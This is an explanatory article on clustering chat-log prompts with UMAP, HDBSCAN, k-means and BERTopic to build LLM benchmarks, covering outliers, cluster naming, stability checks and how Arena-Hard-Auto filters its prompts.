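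McInnes and colleagues tested how much the layouts vary by laying out samples of a data set of a million cell measurements and comparing each with the layout of the full set, after rotating and scaling them to match. With a 5% sample, UMAP's average error was already lower than any t-SNE reached. This is good evidence that the overall shape is stable. It is weaker evidence about the position of individual prompts, since one that lies between two clusters can move from one to the other while the rest of the map stays in place.

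UMAP and HDBSCAN are also an imperfect match, because UMAP deliberately evens out differences in density and HDBSCAN then searches the result for dense regions. UMAP gives even an isolated prompt a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, however distant, so the prompt can land beside a cluster it has little to do with. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes DensMAP, a version designed to preserve density. The standard combination still seems to work reasonably well. Grootendorst cites earlier tests in which UMAP made both HDBSCAN and k-means faster and more accurate.

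### HDBSCAN step by step

HDBSCAN extends an older method, DBSCAN, in which the user chooses a single distance within which points count as close. No single distance suits both a tight cluster of near-identical SQL questions and a loose cluster of travel plans. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes HDBSCAN as trying every distance and keeping the clusters that last over a wide range of them.

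This example applies the procedure in the documentation of the open-source hdbscan library to seven invented prompts placed on a line. Three coding prompts are at 0, 1 and 2, three requests for poetry are at 7, 8 and 9, and a request to identify a fossil is at 20. A cluster must contain at least three prompts.

1. Find each prompt's core distance, which is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. A low core distance means a dense neighbourhood. With k set to 2, the core distance is 1 for the coding prompt in the middle, 2 for the coding prompts on either side of it and 12 for the fossil prompt. The verse prompts have the same values as the coding prompts.
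2. Replace the ordinary distance d(a,b) between two prompts with their mutual reachability distance, max(core(a), core(b), d(a,b)). The fossil prompt is 11 away from the nearest request for verse, but their mutual reachability distance is max(12, 2, 11), or 12. The coding prompt at 2 and the verse prompt at 7 keep their ordinary distance, because max(2, 2, 5) is 5. This step moves isolated prompts farther away, so a single stray prompt is less likely to form a bridge between two clusters.
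3. Connect all the prompts with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins everything with the smallest total distance. The tree here has six links. Four have a length of 2 and hold the coding and verse groups together, one of length 5 joins the two groups, and one of length 12 leads to the fossil prompt.
4. Cut the links from longest to shortest. The fossil prompt separates at 12, the coding and verse groups separate at 5, and both groups fall apart at 2.
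5. Condense this sequence with the minimum cluster size, called min_cluster_size. If a cut separates fewer prompts than the minimum, HDBSCAN treats them as falling out of the cluster and not as a new cluster. The fossil prompt falls out. The cut at 5 leaves two groups of three, so it counts as a real split.
6. Calculate the stability of each cluster and choose the most stable set that doesn't overlap.

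HDBSCAN measures a cluster's stability using λ, which is 1 divided by the cut distance and so rises as that distance shrinks. For each prompt in the cluster, it subtracts the λ at which the cluster formed from the λ at which the prompt leaves, then adds up the differences. The coding cluster forms at λ = 1/5 and breaks up at λ = 1/2, so its stability is 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.9. The verse cluster has the same stability, and HDBSCAN selects both. The fossil prompt belongs to neither, so the library labels it −1, meaning outlier.

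Raising the minimum cluster size from 3 to 4 makes all seven prompts outliers, because neither group is large enough and the library doesn't accept the whole log as one cluster by default.

Stability also determines how finely HDBSCAN divides a subject in a larger log. Suppose 110 coding prompts form a cluster at λ = 1. Ten prompts that mix several languages fall out at λ = 1.5, and the other 100 split at λ = 2 into 60 on Python and 40 on JavaScript. The coding cluster's stability is 10 × 0.5 + 100 × 1 = 105.

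If the Python prompts then stay together until λ = 4 and the JavaScript prompts until λ = 3, the two smaller clusters have a combined stability of 120 + 40 = 160, so HDBSCAN keeps them and discards the parent. If they last only until λ = 2.8 and λ = 2.5, the total is 48 + 20 = 68, and HDBSCAN keeps a single coding cluster. A benchmark with two prompts per cluster would have four coding prompts in the first case and two in the second.

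This comparison also determines whether the ten mixed prompts are assigned to a cluster. They belong to the coding cluster if HDBSCAN keeps it, but become outliers if HDBSCAN keeps the two narrower clusters. A finer division of topics can therefore leave more prompts without a cluster.

A larger k in the core distance makes HDBSCAN treat more prompts as being in sparse regions, which usually means more outliers. The hdbscan library calls this setting min_samples and sets it to the minimum cluster size by default.

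### k-means

k-means places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries to minimise the sum of squared distances:

total = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Here x is a prompt's embedding and c(x) is the centre of its group. The result depends on where the centres start, so users commonly run k-means several times and keep the run with the lowest total.

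For the seven prompts on a line, setting k to 3 gives the obvious groups and a total of 4. With k set to 2, the best solution combines coding and verse and leaves the fossil prompt in its own group, for a total of 77.5. Keeping coding separate and grouping the fossil prompt with verse would give 112. One distant prompt can have this much influence because the distances are squared.

In a large log, the opposite problem is more likely, because k-means tends to split popular subjects further and merge rare ones into their neighbours. Suppose 50 prompts about fossils lie 0.8 from the nearest centre. Giving them their own centre would lower the total squared distance by at most 50 × 0.64, or 32. If the same centre went to a group of 20,000 coding prompts and lowered their average squared distance by only 0.01, the total would fall by 200. If the benchmark then draws equally from every group,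 the popular subjects keep much of their weight.

A builder cannot choose k by minimizing the total, because the total always falls as k rises. In the seven-prompt example it is 283 with one group, 77.5 with two, 4 with three and 0 with seven. The elbow method picks the point where the total stops falling steeply, which here is clearly three. McInnes and Healy warn that such methods are often subjective and hard to apply in practice. A benchmark builder can instead calculate k from the size of the test. A test of 500 prompts with two per group needs 250 groups.

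McInnes and Healy also object that k-means implicitly assumes clusters are round, bell-shaped clouds and that it puts every point into a group, including noise. If the log has no clear topics, k-means still returns k groups, with no indication that anything is wrong. HDBSCAN would leave most of the prompts unassigned, so the builder would at least see the problem.

k-means puts every prompt into a group, which is also an advantage because every prompt can then be sampled. It needs little compute because it compares each prompt with k centres instead of with other prompts. It also doesn't estimate density, so builders can run it on full-length embeddings without UMAP.

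### The Chatbot Arena analysis

The best-known application of UMAP and HDBSCAN to chat prompts is the 2024 analysis of Chatbot Arena, in which Chiang and colleagues checked whether the site's prompts were diverse. They embedded the prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and used UMAP to reduce each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 5. HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 32, then found 600 clusters. GPT-4 Turbo named each cluster from a sample of 10 prompts.

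The largest cluster, poetry writing, held about 1% of the prompts, and the other clusters quickly dropped in size to below 0.5%. The cluster centres also had low similarity to one another. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the prompts are diverse, with a long tail of small topics.

The conclusion is plausible, but the number of clusters is weak evidence for it because that number depends heavily on the settings. If the run covered all of the roughly 240,000 conversations the site had collected, a topic needed only 0.013% of the log to qualify as a cluster. A higher minimum cluster size would have produced fewer and larger clusters from the same prompts. The later run behind Arena-Hard-Auto produced about 4,000 clusters. Chiang and colleagues don't report how many prompts HDBSCAN left as outliers, so the 600 clusters could cover most of the log or less than half of it.

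Their figures for eight of the clusters show how unevenly HDBSCAN can divide subjects:

| Cluster | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Poetry writing | 1.1% |
| Linguistic analysis and wordplay | 0.7% |
| Travel itineraries | 0.4% |
| C/C++ multi-threading | 0.3% |
| Python game programming | 0.2% |
| SQL queries | 0.2% |
| Python basics | 0.2% |
| Film recommendations | 0.2% |

The four programming clusters together hold 0.9% of the prompts, less than the poetry cluster alone. A sampler that took two prompts from each cluster would pick eight programming prompts and two poetry prompts. Programming prompts probably form several separate dense regions because they name specific languages and tools, whereas requests for poems use similar words even when their subjects differ.

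### Prompts without a cluster

Outlier prompts matter more in a benchmark than in a study of topics. A researcher who only wants an overview of the topics in a chat log can ignore them. But if a benchmark samples only from clusters, it will contain no outlier prompts, and reweighting the scores afterwards cannot fix this because there are no outlier scores to reweight.

HDBSCAN can leave a large share of prompts as outliers. In SWE-chat, the collection of prompts to coding agents, Baumann and colleagues reduced the embeddings from 768 numbers to 20 and ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 520 and a k of 5. This produced 20 clusters of 534 to 4,182 prompts, which together covered 47.6% of the prompts that reached this step. The other 32,835 prompts (52.4%) were outliers. Because cleaning had already removed many prompts, the clusters hold only about 13% of the 229,000 in the full collection.

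Baumann and colleagues attribute the outliers to the diversity of what developers ask. That is probably part of the reason, but the minimum cluster size must also contribute. A tight group of 400 prompts about database migrations would be too small to form its own cluster, so all 400 would be outliers unless a larger cluster absorbed them. The setting is reasonable for their purpose of summarising the main topics in a single chart, but a benchmark built from the same 20 clusters would leave out most of the log.

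Some outliers are garbled text or fragments unsuitable for a test. Others are ordinary requests on rare subjects, or requests that combine two subjects and so lie between their clusters, such as a request for a poem that explains a Python error. These requests could be good test material, since a model is less likely to have been trained on similar ones.

Dropping outliers can also shift the domain weights among the remaining prompts. Suppose a log contains 60% coding prompts, 30% everyday questions and 10% writing prompts, and HDBSCAN leaves 40% of the coding prompts, 60% of the everyday questions and 50% of the writing prompts unassigned. Of every 100 prompts, 36 coding, 12 everyday and 5 writing prompts remain. Coding's share of the pool therefore rises from 60% to 68% before any sampling.

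A low outlier share doesn't guarantee useful clusters, because many users can write similar messages that form a dense cluster but wouldn't make good test questions. In *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, Dange and Lopez (2026) ran BERTopic on 344 messages that students had sent to a physics course's chatbot, and only 33 (just under 10%) were outliers. But the largest cluster, with 130 messages, was mostly small talk such as "What's up fizzbot?".

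A different method can achieve much higher coverage. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They embedded the first ten exchanges of each conversation as 3,072 numbers, then used a fast version of k-means to form 500 narrow groups for each country. They merged the groups with the most similar centres, aiming for around 50 topics per country, and got 36 to 53.

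A language model checked the merged clusters and flagged those without one clear subject. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella broke these up and compared each conversation in them with the centres of the remaining topics. They reassigned a conversation to a topic only if its similarity was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for that topic (a z-score of 1.5). For example, if similarities to a health topic averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold would be 0.62.

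The final topics covered 91% to 95% of conversations in each country. k-means had assigned every conversation to a cluster at the start, so only those in flagged clusters could be left out. The high coverage therefore doesn't show that these conversations formed clearer groups than SWE-chat's prompts. The conversations left out were typically very short, off-topic, in several languages or full of code, so a benchmark that dropped them would underrepresent multilingual and coding prompts.

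### What to do with the outliers

A builder can drop the outlier prompts, reassign them to existing clusters, cluster them again or sample them as a separate group. To compare these options, we can use a log with SWE-chat's proportions (20 clusters and 52.4% outliers) and a 500-prompt benchmark that draws equally from every group. We assume that reassigned outliers spread over the clusters in proportion to cluster size, and that a second round of clustering finds 40 new clusters.

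| Treatment | Groups | Former outliers in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 | 0 |
| Reassign all to the nearest cluster | 20 | about 262 |
| Cluster them again | 60 | about 333 |
| Sample them as one group | 21 | about 24 |

Dropping outliers is the simplest option and removes some junk along with the unusual requests. It makes sense if the builder wants typical examples of common topics. The builder can't then claim that the benchmark covers everything users ask, and should at least report how many outliers were dropped.

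Reassignment is easy with BERTopic's built-in reduce_outliers function. The builder can set a minimum similarity below which a prompt stays unassigned. Without one, every prompt joins its nearest cluster, which removes much of the difference between HDBSCAN and k-means. Even the "hi" from the earlier five-prompt example would have to join the code or the poems. The clusters become less coherent, and a score labelled "poetry" may partly reflect prompts that have nothing to do with poems. Reassignment also reserves no places for a rare subject, so a question about fossils in a cluster of 2,000 geography prompts can be picked but probably won't be.

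Clustering the outliers again, usually with a smaller minimum size, can recover topics that were too small for the first round. In SWE-chat, a minimum of 50 instead of 520 might well find dozens of topics among the 32,835 outliers. Some of the new clusters may be chance groupings, which UMAP can produce from noise. Others may be fringes of old clusters, so that a subject such as debugging appears twice and gets twice as many prompts. The builder therefore needs to merge duplicates afterwards. BERTopic can do this by running HDBSCAN on the topics themselves. A topic with no close match is then an outlier and stays separate.

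Sampling the outliers as a separate group keeps the clusters clean and still gives every prompt a chance of selection, but it is hard to decide how many places the group should have. In the example, drawing equally from each group gives the outliers 24 of the 500 places, under 5% of the benchmark, although they make up more than half of the log. Allocating places in proportion to size would give them 262. The outliers also need stricter filtering because they contain more junk, and a model's average score on them doesn't measure its performance on any particular subject. For a benchmark meant to represent real use, a separate group with a proportional number of places is still the most defensible treatment, since it doesn't assign the outliers a topic.

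### Choosing between HDBSCAN and k-means

HDBSCAN is the better choice when the builder doesn't know how many topics the log contains, expects their sizes to vary widely and wants coherent clusters with clear names. It can isolate a small, tight topic that k-means would merge into a larger one. It also suits a benchmark meant to contain clear examples of each topic, where losing prompts that fall between topics does little harm. The builder has to check the share of outliers and try several minimum cluster sizes, because a single setting can turn half the log into outliers.

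k-means is preferable when every prompt must have a group, when the size of the benchmark fixes the number of groups, or when the log is too large for slower methods. It works best on fairly uniform texts, such as Clio's short descriptions of conversations, which contain less of the noise that k-means handles badly.

Builders who want wide coverage without choosing the final number of topics in advance can follow Roy Chowdhury and Garimella and start with far more k-means groups than they need, then merge them. When k-means splits popular subjects into several groups, merging rejoins many of the pieces. But merging cannot separate a rare subject that k-means has mixed into a larger group, so the first round needs enough groups to keep rare subjects apart.

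## Naming, merging and checking the clusters

HDBSCAN and k-means return groups of prompts that are numbered but not named. A builder can leave them unnamed if the only goal is to take two prompts from each group, but needs names to drop unsuitable topics, combine narrow clusters into broad ones or report a model's score by subject.

### Keywords from class-based TF-IDF

By default, BERTopic names a cluster with a few words that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere. It finds them with class-based TF-IDF, which Grootendorst adapted from TF-IDF, an older measure of a word's importance to a single document. BERTopic joins all the prompts in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a score:

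score = f(t,c) × log(1 + A/f(t))

Here f(t,c) is the number of times word t occurs in cluster c, f(t) is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The logarithm shrinks as a word becomes more common overall.

Suppose a log has 10 clusters of 1,000 words each, so A is 1,000, and one cluster holds questions about Python. With natural logarithms, three of its words score as follows:

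| Word | Count in the Python cluster | Count in all clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | 30 | 40 | 97.7 |
| the | 50 | 500 | 54.9 |
| loop | 10 | 10 | 46.2 |

"Python" ranks first, but "the" ranks above "loop", even though no other cluster contains "loop". Very common words drop out of the top ranks only when there are many clusters. With 600 clusters that use "the" equally often, its total count would be 30,000 and its score would fall to 1.6.

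Dange and Lopez had only nine clusters of student messages. For the largest one, which was mostly small talk, BERTopic's top five words were "the", "to", "and", "is" and "you", so the researchers had to read the messages to name the cluster. Deleting such words before counting is an easy fix, but small talk has few distinctive words to take their place.

BERTopic counts words only after clustering, so the keywords don't affect the initial clusters. If the builder asks for fewer topics, BERTopic repeatedly merges the smallest topic into the one with the most similar word scores until it reaches the requested number. Rare subjects lose their own topics first, which is a poor fit for a benchmark meant to reserve places for them.

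### Labels written by a language model

Keyword lists are awkward to read, so most builders show a language model some of a cluster's prompts and ask for a title. The title can describe only the prompts shown. For Arena Explorer, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 prompts per cluster, each under 100 words and from the top 20% of the cluster by HDBSCAN probability.

Such prompts are easy to summarise but may not be typical. In a debugging cluster, this rule favours one-line questions over prompts with long pasted programs, so the cluster may get a title that fits beginners' questions even if most of its prompts are much harder. Tang and colleagues also named the clusters before adding the outliers, so the outliers could not affect the names.

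*One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes that AI tools wrote, shows how much a cluster's name can differ from its contents. The study grouped 618 errors with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and a language model named each cluster from the 20 errors nearest its most central member. The model named the largest cluster, with 111 errors, after omissions of allergies and medications, but 20 of those errors came from the search for invented facts, the opposite kind of error.

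One alternative is to show the model examples that differ as much as possible. *TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly adds the text farthest from those already chosen, up to a fixed number such as 32. This covers the whole cluster but tends to pick up stray texts, which can make the label too vague.

*Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling* (Khandelwal, 2025) compared four ways of choosing ten documents from each BERTopic cluster. The most diverse selection, with one document from each subtopic, ranked third on both news articles and newsgroup posts. Random documents from the largest subtopic ranked first on the news articles and second on the newsgroup posts.

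This is weak evidence against diversity, because labels were scored by their average cosine similarity to the cluster's documents and no people rated them. A label can score well on this measure if it fits most of the documents, even if it doesn't fit the rest. The experiment is better evidence that the selection of documents matters. One group of sports stories was labeled "Clean Competition Initiative", "Sprinters' Drug Test Dilemma" or "Doping Bans in Professional Tennis", depending on which documents the model was given.

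Jung and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini with examples from the cluster and from nearby clusters, and asked for a name and description that fit the cluster but not its neighbours. This makes a label such as "programming help" less likely for a cluster that contains only React questions, since the neighbouring clusters are about programming too.

Keywords are still useful alongside sample prompts. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that a cluster's key terms influenced the labels most, followed by the titles of representative papers. Titles of highly cited papers could mislead, because those papers often don't represent their clusters. BERTopic draws its keywords from every prompt in a cluster. For chat prompts, it is sensible to combine these keywords with a random sample of the cluster's prompts and a few prompts from neighbouring clusters.

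### Building broad categories

Hundreds of narrow clusters are too many to read or compare. For Arena Explorer, published in February 2025, Tang and colleagues first grouped about 52,000 prompts with a minimum cluster size of 20. They then ran nearly the same pipeline on the clusters' names and descriptions to get broad categories, and named each category from the names of all the narrow clusters in it.

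The three largest categories were Tech Programming, Creative Writing, and Puzzles & Math. Several broad categories had similar meanings at first, so Tang and colleagues raised the minimum cluster size in the second round to get fewer, more distinct ones.

The second round counts every narrow cluster once, whatever its size. If programming has forty narrow clusters and poetry has one, the forty programming names form a dense region, while poetry has to join a wider writing category even if its cluster is larger than any of the forty. This round also uses only the cluster names, not the prompts, so a misleading name can put a whole cluster in the wrong category. The embedding model also affects the categories, and a newer one gave AI its own category.

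Jung and colleagues instead had a language model sort the clusters into categories. They grouped the prompts from 135,634 LMArena votes into 400 k-means clusters, then gave GPT-5.2 the name and description of every cluster. They asked for six to ten top-level categories, with an average of five middle-level categories in each, and told the model not to force an even spread. The final version has 8 top-level and 53 middle-level categories.

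Jung and colleagues found that building categories fully automatically, as in the Clio system of Tamkin and colleagues, did not consistently keep them at the same level of abstraction. They manually added 10% of the higher-level categories and reassigned 13% of the clusters, or about 52 of the 400. Without this review, about one cluster in eight may be in a category that a careful reader would change.

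Three of the eight top-level categories are technical: Software Development; Data, AI & Machine Learning; and Infrastructure & DevOps. If a benchmark drew the same number of prompts from each category, these three would make up 37.5% of it, compared with 16.7% if they were merged into one.

Raffel and colleagues build categories from the bottom up, starting with far more clusters than they need and asking a language model whether pairs of close neighbours belong together. The model is given only the names and descriptions of the pair and of other nearby clusters. "Soccer" and "Basketball" may look separate on their own, but a neighbouring "Baseball" cluster suggests that all three belong under sports. A merge needs two yes answers from the model, and each cluster can merge only once per round. The process stops when no more pairs get two yes answers.

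This method made over 92% fewer model calls than methods that send every document to a language model. Raffel and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, which are longer and tidier than chat prompts.

### Specific clusters or reliable scores

Jung and colleagues tried k-means with 100 to 600 clusters, in steps of 100. Clusters at k = 400 and above contained significantly more distinct terms than those at lower values, so their topics were more specific. But more clusters meant fewer votes in each, and the probability that two models' score distributions overlapped rose almost linearly with k. They chose 400 as a compromise.

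A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Each vote compares two of the 53 models in the data, so the average model has about 5,100 comparisons. If these are spread evenly over the groups and we ignore ties, a model with a win rate of 50% has the following margins of error:

| Groups | Comparisons per model in each group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 top-level categories | 640 | ±4 points |
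| 53 middle-level categories | 97 | ±10 points |
| 100 clusters | 51 | ±14 points |
| 400 clusters | 13 | ±27 points |
| 600 clusters | 9 | ±34 points |

With 400 clusters, only very large differences between models are detectable within a typical cluster. This is a good reason to use narrow clusters to describe the log and broad categories to compare scores.

The builders of a fixed benchmark that draws two prompts from each cluster can make the clusters as narrow as they like, because they don't need a reliable score for every cluster. They still need broad categories to report scores by subject, since two prompts give almost no information about a model's ability in an area.

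### Checking whether the clusters are sound

The silhouette score checks how well each prompt fits its cluster by comparing distances:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the prompt's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the prompt is closer to another cluster than to its own.

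In the earlier example, the coding prompts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the poetry prompts at 7, 8 and 9. For the middle coding prompt, a is 1 and b is 7, so it scores (7 − 1)/7, or 0.86. If we force the fossil prompt at 20 into the poetry cluster, it scores (19 − 12)/19, or 0.37. That score is positive only because the coding prompts are even farther away.

In practice, silhouette scores are often close to zero. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) compared four topic models on news articles, newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts. Their average silhouettes in the full embedding space ranged from 0.009 to 0.063. BERTopic had the highest, although Egger's own method matched the known categories better. Scores calculated after UMAP are usually higher, because UMAP has already pulled neighbours together. The silhouette is therefore more useful for comparing runs in the same space than for showing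 that clusters are meaningful. Raffel and colleagues use it only to find a minimum plausible number of clusters, then make many more.

Reading prompts is a more direct check if the sample is random. If 20 random prompts from a large cluster all fit its name, up to about 14% of the cluster could still be off topic, at 95% confidence. Twenty prompts from the core of the cluster would be much weaker evidence.

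A language model can do some of this reading. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) presents a test that works for both people and models. The annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster, names the cluster, and then rates how well each of seven other documents fits that name. These seven are chosen to range from typical to marginal, and an unrelated document serves as a control.

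The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on this test. But human annotators often disagreed about BERTopic's clusters. Krippendorff's alpha for their fit ratings (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.57 for Wikipedia articles and 0.32 for US bills, compared with 0.80 for clusters made from Wikipedia's own category labels. The gap suggests that some of BERTopic's clusters had no clear shared subject, although the human study covered only eight topics per method and dataset.

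Builders can adapt this test by having a model name a cluster from ten random prompts, then asking it whether other prompts fit the name, half from the same cluster and half from neighbouring ones. If the model rejects many prompts from the cluster, the cluster is mixed or the name is too narrow. If it accepts many from the neighbours, the name is too broad or the clusters overlap.

### The odd-one-out test

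In another test, people look for an intruder without seeing any label. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, showed annotators three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. Fifteen people judged 25 such triplets and found the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

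The clusters grouped conversations by user behaviour, such as how people phrase requests and respond to answers, rather than by topic. The result shows that embedding and clustering can produce groups that people recognise. It doesn't show that neighbouring clusters are distinct, because an intruder drawn at random from hundreds of clusters will usually come from a distant one. To check for duplicate topics, a builder can take the intruder from the nearest cluster instead. The annotators also read model-written descriptions, so the test could not reveal errors in them.

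Mehri and colleagues also compared embeddings of these descriptions with embeddings of raw conversations, to see how closely language models that simulate users resemble real users. Every simulator looked similar to real users when raw conversations were embedded, but the differences were much larger with descriptions of behaviour.

Mehri and colleagues attribute the similarity in the raw text to shared words and subject matter, which is plausible because each simulator received the goal of a real conversation. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by their description embeddings at least 90.9% of the time, so the differences were not just noise from the clustering. But the researchers didn't run the odd-one-out test on clusters of raw conversations, so the comparison doesn't show which clusters people would find more coherent. For a benchmark that aims to cover subjects,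 raw text's tendency to cluster by subject might even be an advantage.

### Do the same clusters come back?

Researchers long neglected to check whether a second run would find the same topics. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) reviewed 35 papers that proposed new neural topic models and found none that compared the models' stability.

*ibUMAP* (2026) ran the standard UMAP software five times on each dataset and found that, without a fixed random seed, the output was never identical across all five runs. Fixing the seed only hides this variation, and a builder who relies on a single run can't know how typical its result is.

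*One note in three* repeated its clustering with three seeds and got 17, 20 and 21 clusters. The adjusted Rand index between pairs of runs ranged from 0.667 to 0.808 and averaged 0.727. Egger reports about 0.72 for standard topic-modelling software, but his own method competes with that software, so he has an interest in showing that it is unstable. At these values, most of the structure returns from run to run, but many items change groups.

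The choice of settings can affect the clusters more than the random seed does. Across 24 combinations of settings, *One note in three* found between 17 and 54 clusters and left between 33 and 119 of the 618 errors unassigned. The 111-member cluster split into smaller ones in all but one combination. Clusters from a log of tens of thousands of prompts may be more stable than those from such a small collection.

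*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) reports 1,140 runs of BERTopic on two text collections, mostly with varying settings. On the larger collection, the number of outlier sentences ranged from 41,846 to 62,180, and the size of the 20th-largest topic ranged from 117 to 1,421. Both the settings and the random numbers varied, so these ranges don't separate their effects.

A practical response is to keep the topics that reappear across several runs. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) scored each topic by whether it reappeared under five other seeds. One topic could match several in another run, so a coding topic that split into Python and JavaScript would still count as reappearing. The researchers then reviewed the topics by hand.

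The manual review is necessary because a method can make the same mistake every time. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA, an older topic model that uses word counts, on 50 artificial text collections with known topics, fitting the model 50 times to each collection. The fits generally agreed with one another more than with the true topics.

Jung and colleagues checked whether a conclusion survives when the clusters change. They repeated their pipeline twice for each of the six values of k. For each middle-level category, they measured how far the ranking of models differed from the overall ranking, then took the fifth of categories with the largest differences and the fifth with the smallest. They reported 86% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, on which of these two groups a prompt fell into. This doesn't mean that 86% of prompts returned to the same cluster.

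Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0.71 with 86% agreement implies chance agreement of about 52%, which is what two groups of similar size would give. The check supports the finding that certain kinds of prompts produce unusual rankings. But a Python prompt could move from "web development" to "data analysis" between runs and still count as agreement if both categories had unusual rankings.

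Mehri and colleagues' ranking of simulators also changed little when they varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000. The rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.94 with the ranking at their standard setting of 500 clusters.

To test whether a benchmark is stable, its developers can repeat both the clustering and the sampling with several seeds and settings, then compare the domain weights and model rankings. If coding receives 35% of the prompts in one run and 50% in another, the choice of run changes what the benchmark measures, even if every cluster has a sensible name.

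## How Arena-Hard-Auto picks its clusters and prompts

Arena-Hard-Auto's builders applied nearly all of the steps described so far to one log, and they have published several descriptions of how they did it. In every description they started with 200,000 prompts and ended with 500, but the descriptions differ on which clusters and prompts passed the filter in between.

### From 200,000 prompts to 4,000 topics

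Before clustering, Li and colleagues removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English conversations from the 200,000 LMArena prompts, which left 75,000. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test multi-turn or non-English conversations.

Arena-Hard-Auto deletes every duplicate prompt, which is stricter than the rule for Chatbot Arena's own leaderboard. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes capping each of the leaderboard's roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. Arena-Hard-Auto takes two prompts per topic and doesn't try to match how often people make each request, so it can delete all the duplicates.

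Li and colleagues then clustered the prompts with the same embedding model and steps that Chiang and colleagues had used to analyze the site. They got more than 4,000 topics, so the average topic had fewer than 19 prompts. The topics were small enough that OpenCV, a software library for image processing, had its own topic.

### The seven criteria

Many of these topics make poor test material, so a language model, called the annotator, scores each prompt's quality against seven criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria from the June 2024 version of Li and colleagues' paper and gives the share of the 75,000 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled as meeting each one.

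| Criterion | Question for the annotator | Prompts that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the prompt ask for a well-defined output, with no ambiguity? | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Does it test knowledge of a particular field? | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Does it have several components, variables or levels of depth? | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Does it require the model to analyse a problem and work out a solution? | 34.9% |
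| Creativity | Does it need a creative approach or solution? | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Does the answer have to be technically correct and precise? | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Does it relate to real-world uses? | 87.9% |

All seven criteria count equally, and the average prompt met about 3.4 of them. The real-world application criterion does little to separate good prompts from bad ones, because almost nine in ten prompts meet it.

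Some of the wording was looser when LMSYS first published the criteria two months earlier. The domain knowledge criterion then required only that a prompt cover one or more specific domains, which a question about cake arguably does. If a builder reuses the criteria, the scores are likely to depend partly on the wording.

Li, Chiang and Dunlap had a different annotator, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, apply the criteria to more than a million Arena prompts. Their examples show how the scoring works:

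| Prompt, shortened | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A bare "hello" | None | 0 |
| What is cake? | Real-world application | 1 |
| Ten sentences that end with "apple" | Specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
| The start of a story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America | Specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
| A nutrient solution for hydroponic lettuce, with exact amounts | All except creativity | 6 |
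| The integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line, step by step | All except creativity | 6 |
| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | All | 7 |

The integral is a textbook problem, and most strong models will have seen it and its answer, √π, in training. It still scores 6 because the criteria describe the kind of work a prompt requires, not how hard that work is for a current model.

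A minimum score of 6 lets a prompt miss only one of the seven criteria. A coding or mathematics question can miss creativity and still pass. A request for a story or poem usually involves neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy, so it scores at most 5, however hard the piece is to write well. The threshold therefore excludes most creative writing. In the examples, the only creative prompt that passes asks for computer code.

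### From prompt scores to cluster scores

BenchBuilder also averages the quality scores within each cluster. Li and colleagues give four examples, with cluster means based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores:

| Cluster | Mean score | Example prompt, shortened | Score of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and well-being | 2.7 | A slangy greeting | 0 |
| US presidents | 3.2 | Who was president in 1975? | 4 |
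| Physics problems | 5.0 | Find an accelerating plane's final speed and the net force on it | 6 |
| OpenCV image processing | 5.5 | Count the faces in each frame of a video | 7 |

Game development and mathematical proofs were among the topics with high mean scores. Flirting by text message and design styles and their influences were among those with low scores. LMSYS cites the design cluster as an example of trivial or ambiguous questions, which is a harsh description because one answer about design history can easily be better than another.

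The mean of 2.7 for greetings is surprisingly high, because a plain greeting meets none of the criteria. Either the cluster contained other kinds of prompts or GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the greetings too high.

Filtering by cluster mean lets a builder remove a whole topic at once. This protects against errors in individual scores, since a greeting that gets a 6 by mistake is still removed with the other greetings. But it also removes demanding prompts on easy topics. For example, a traveller might ask for a two-week itinerary with a fixed budget, three dietary restrictions and a wheelchair user in the group. If most of the cluster consists of requests like "things to do in Rome", the detailed request will probably be removed too.

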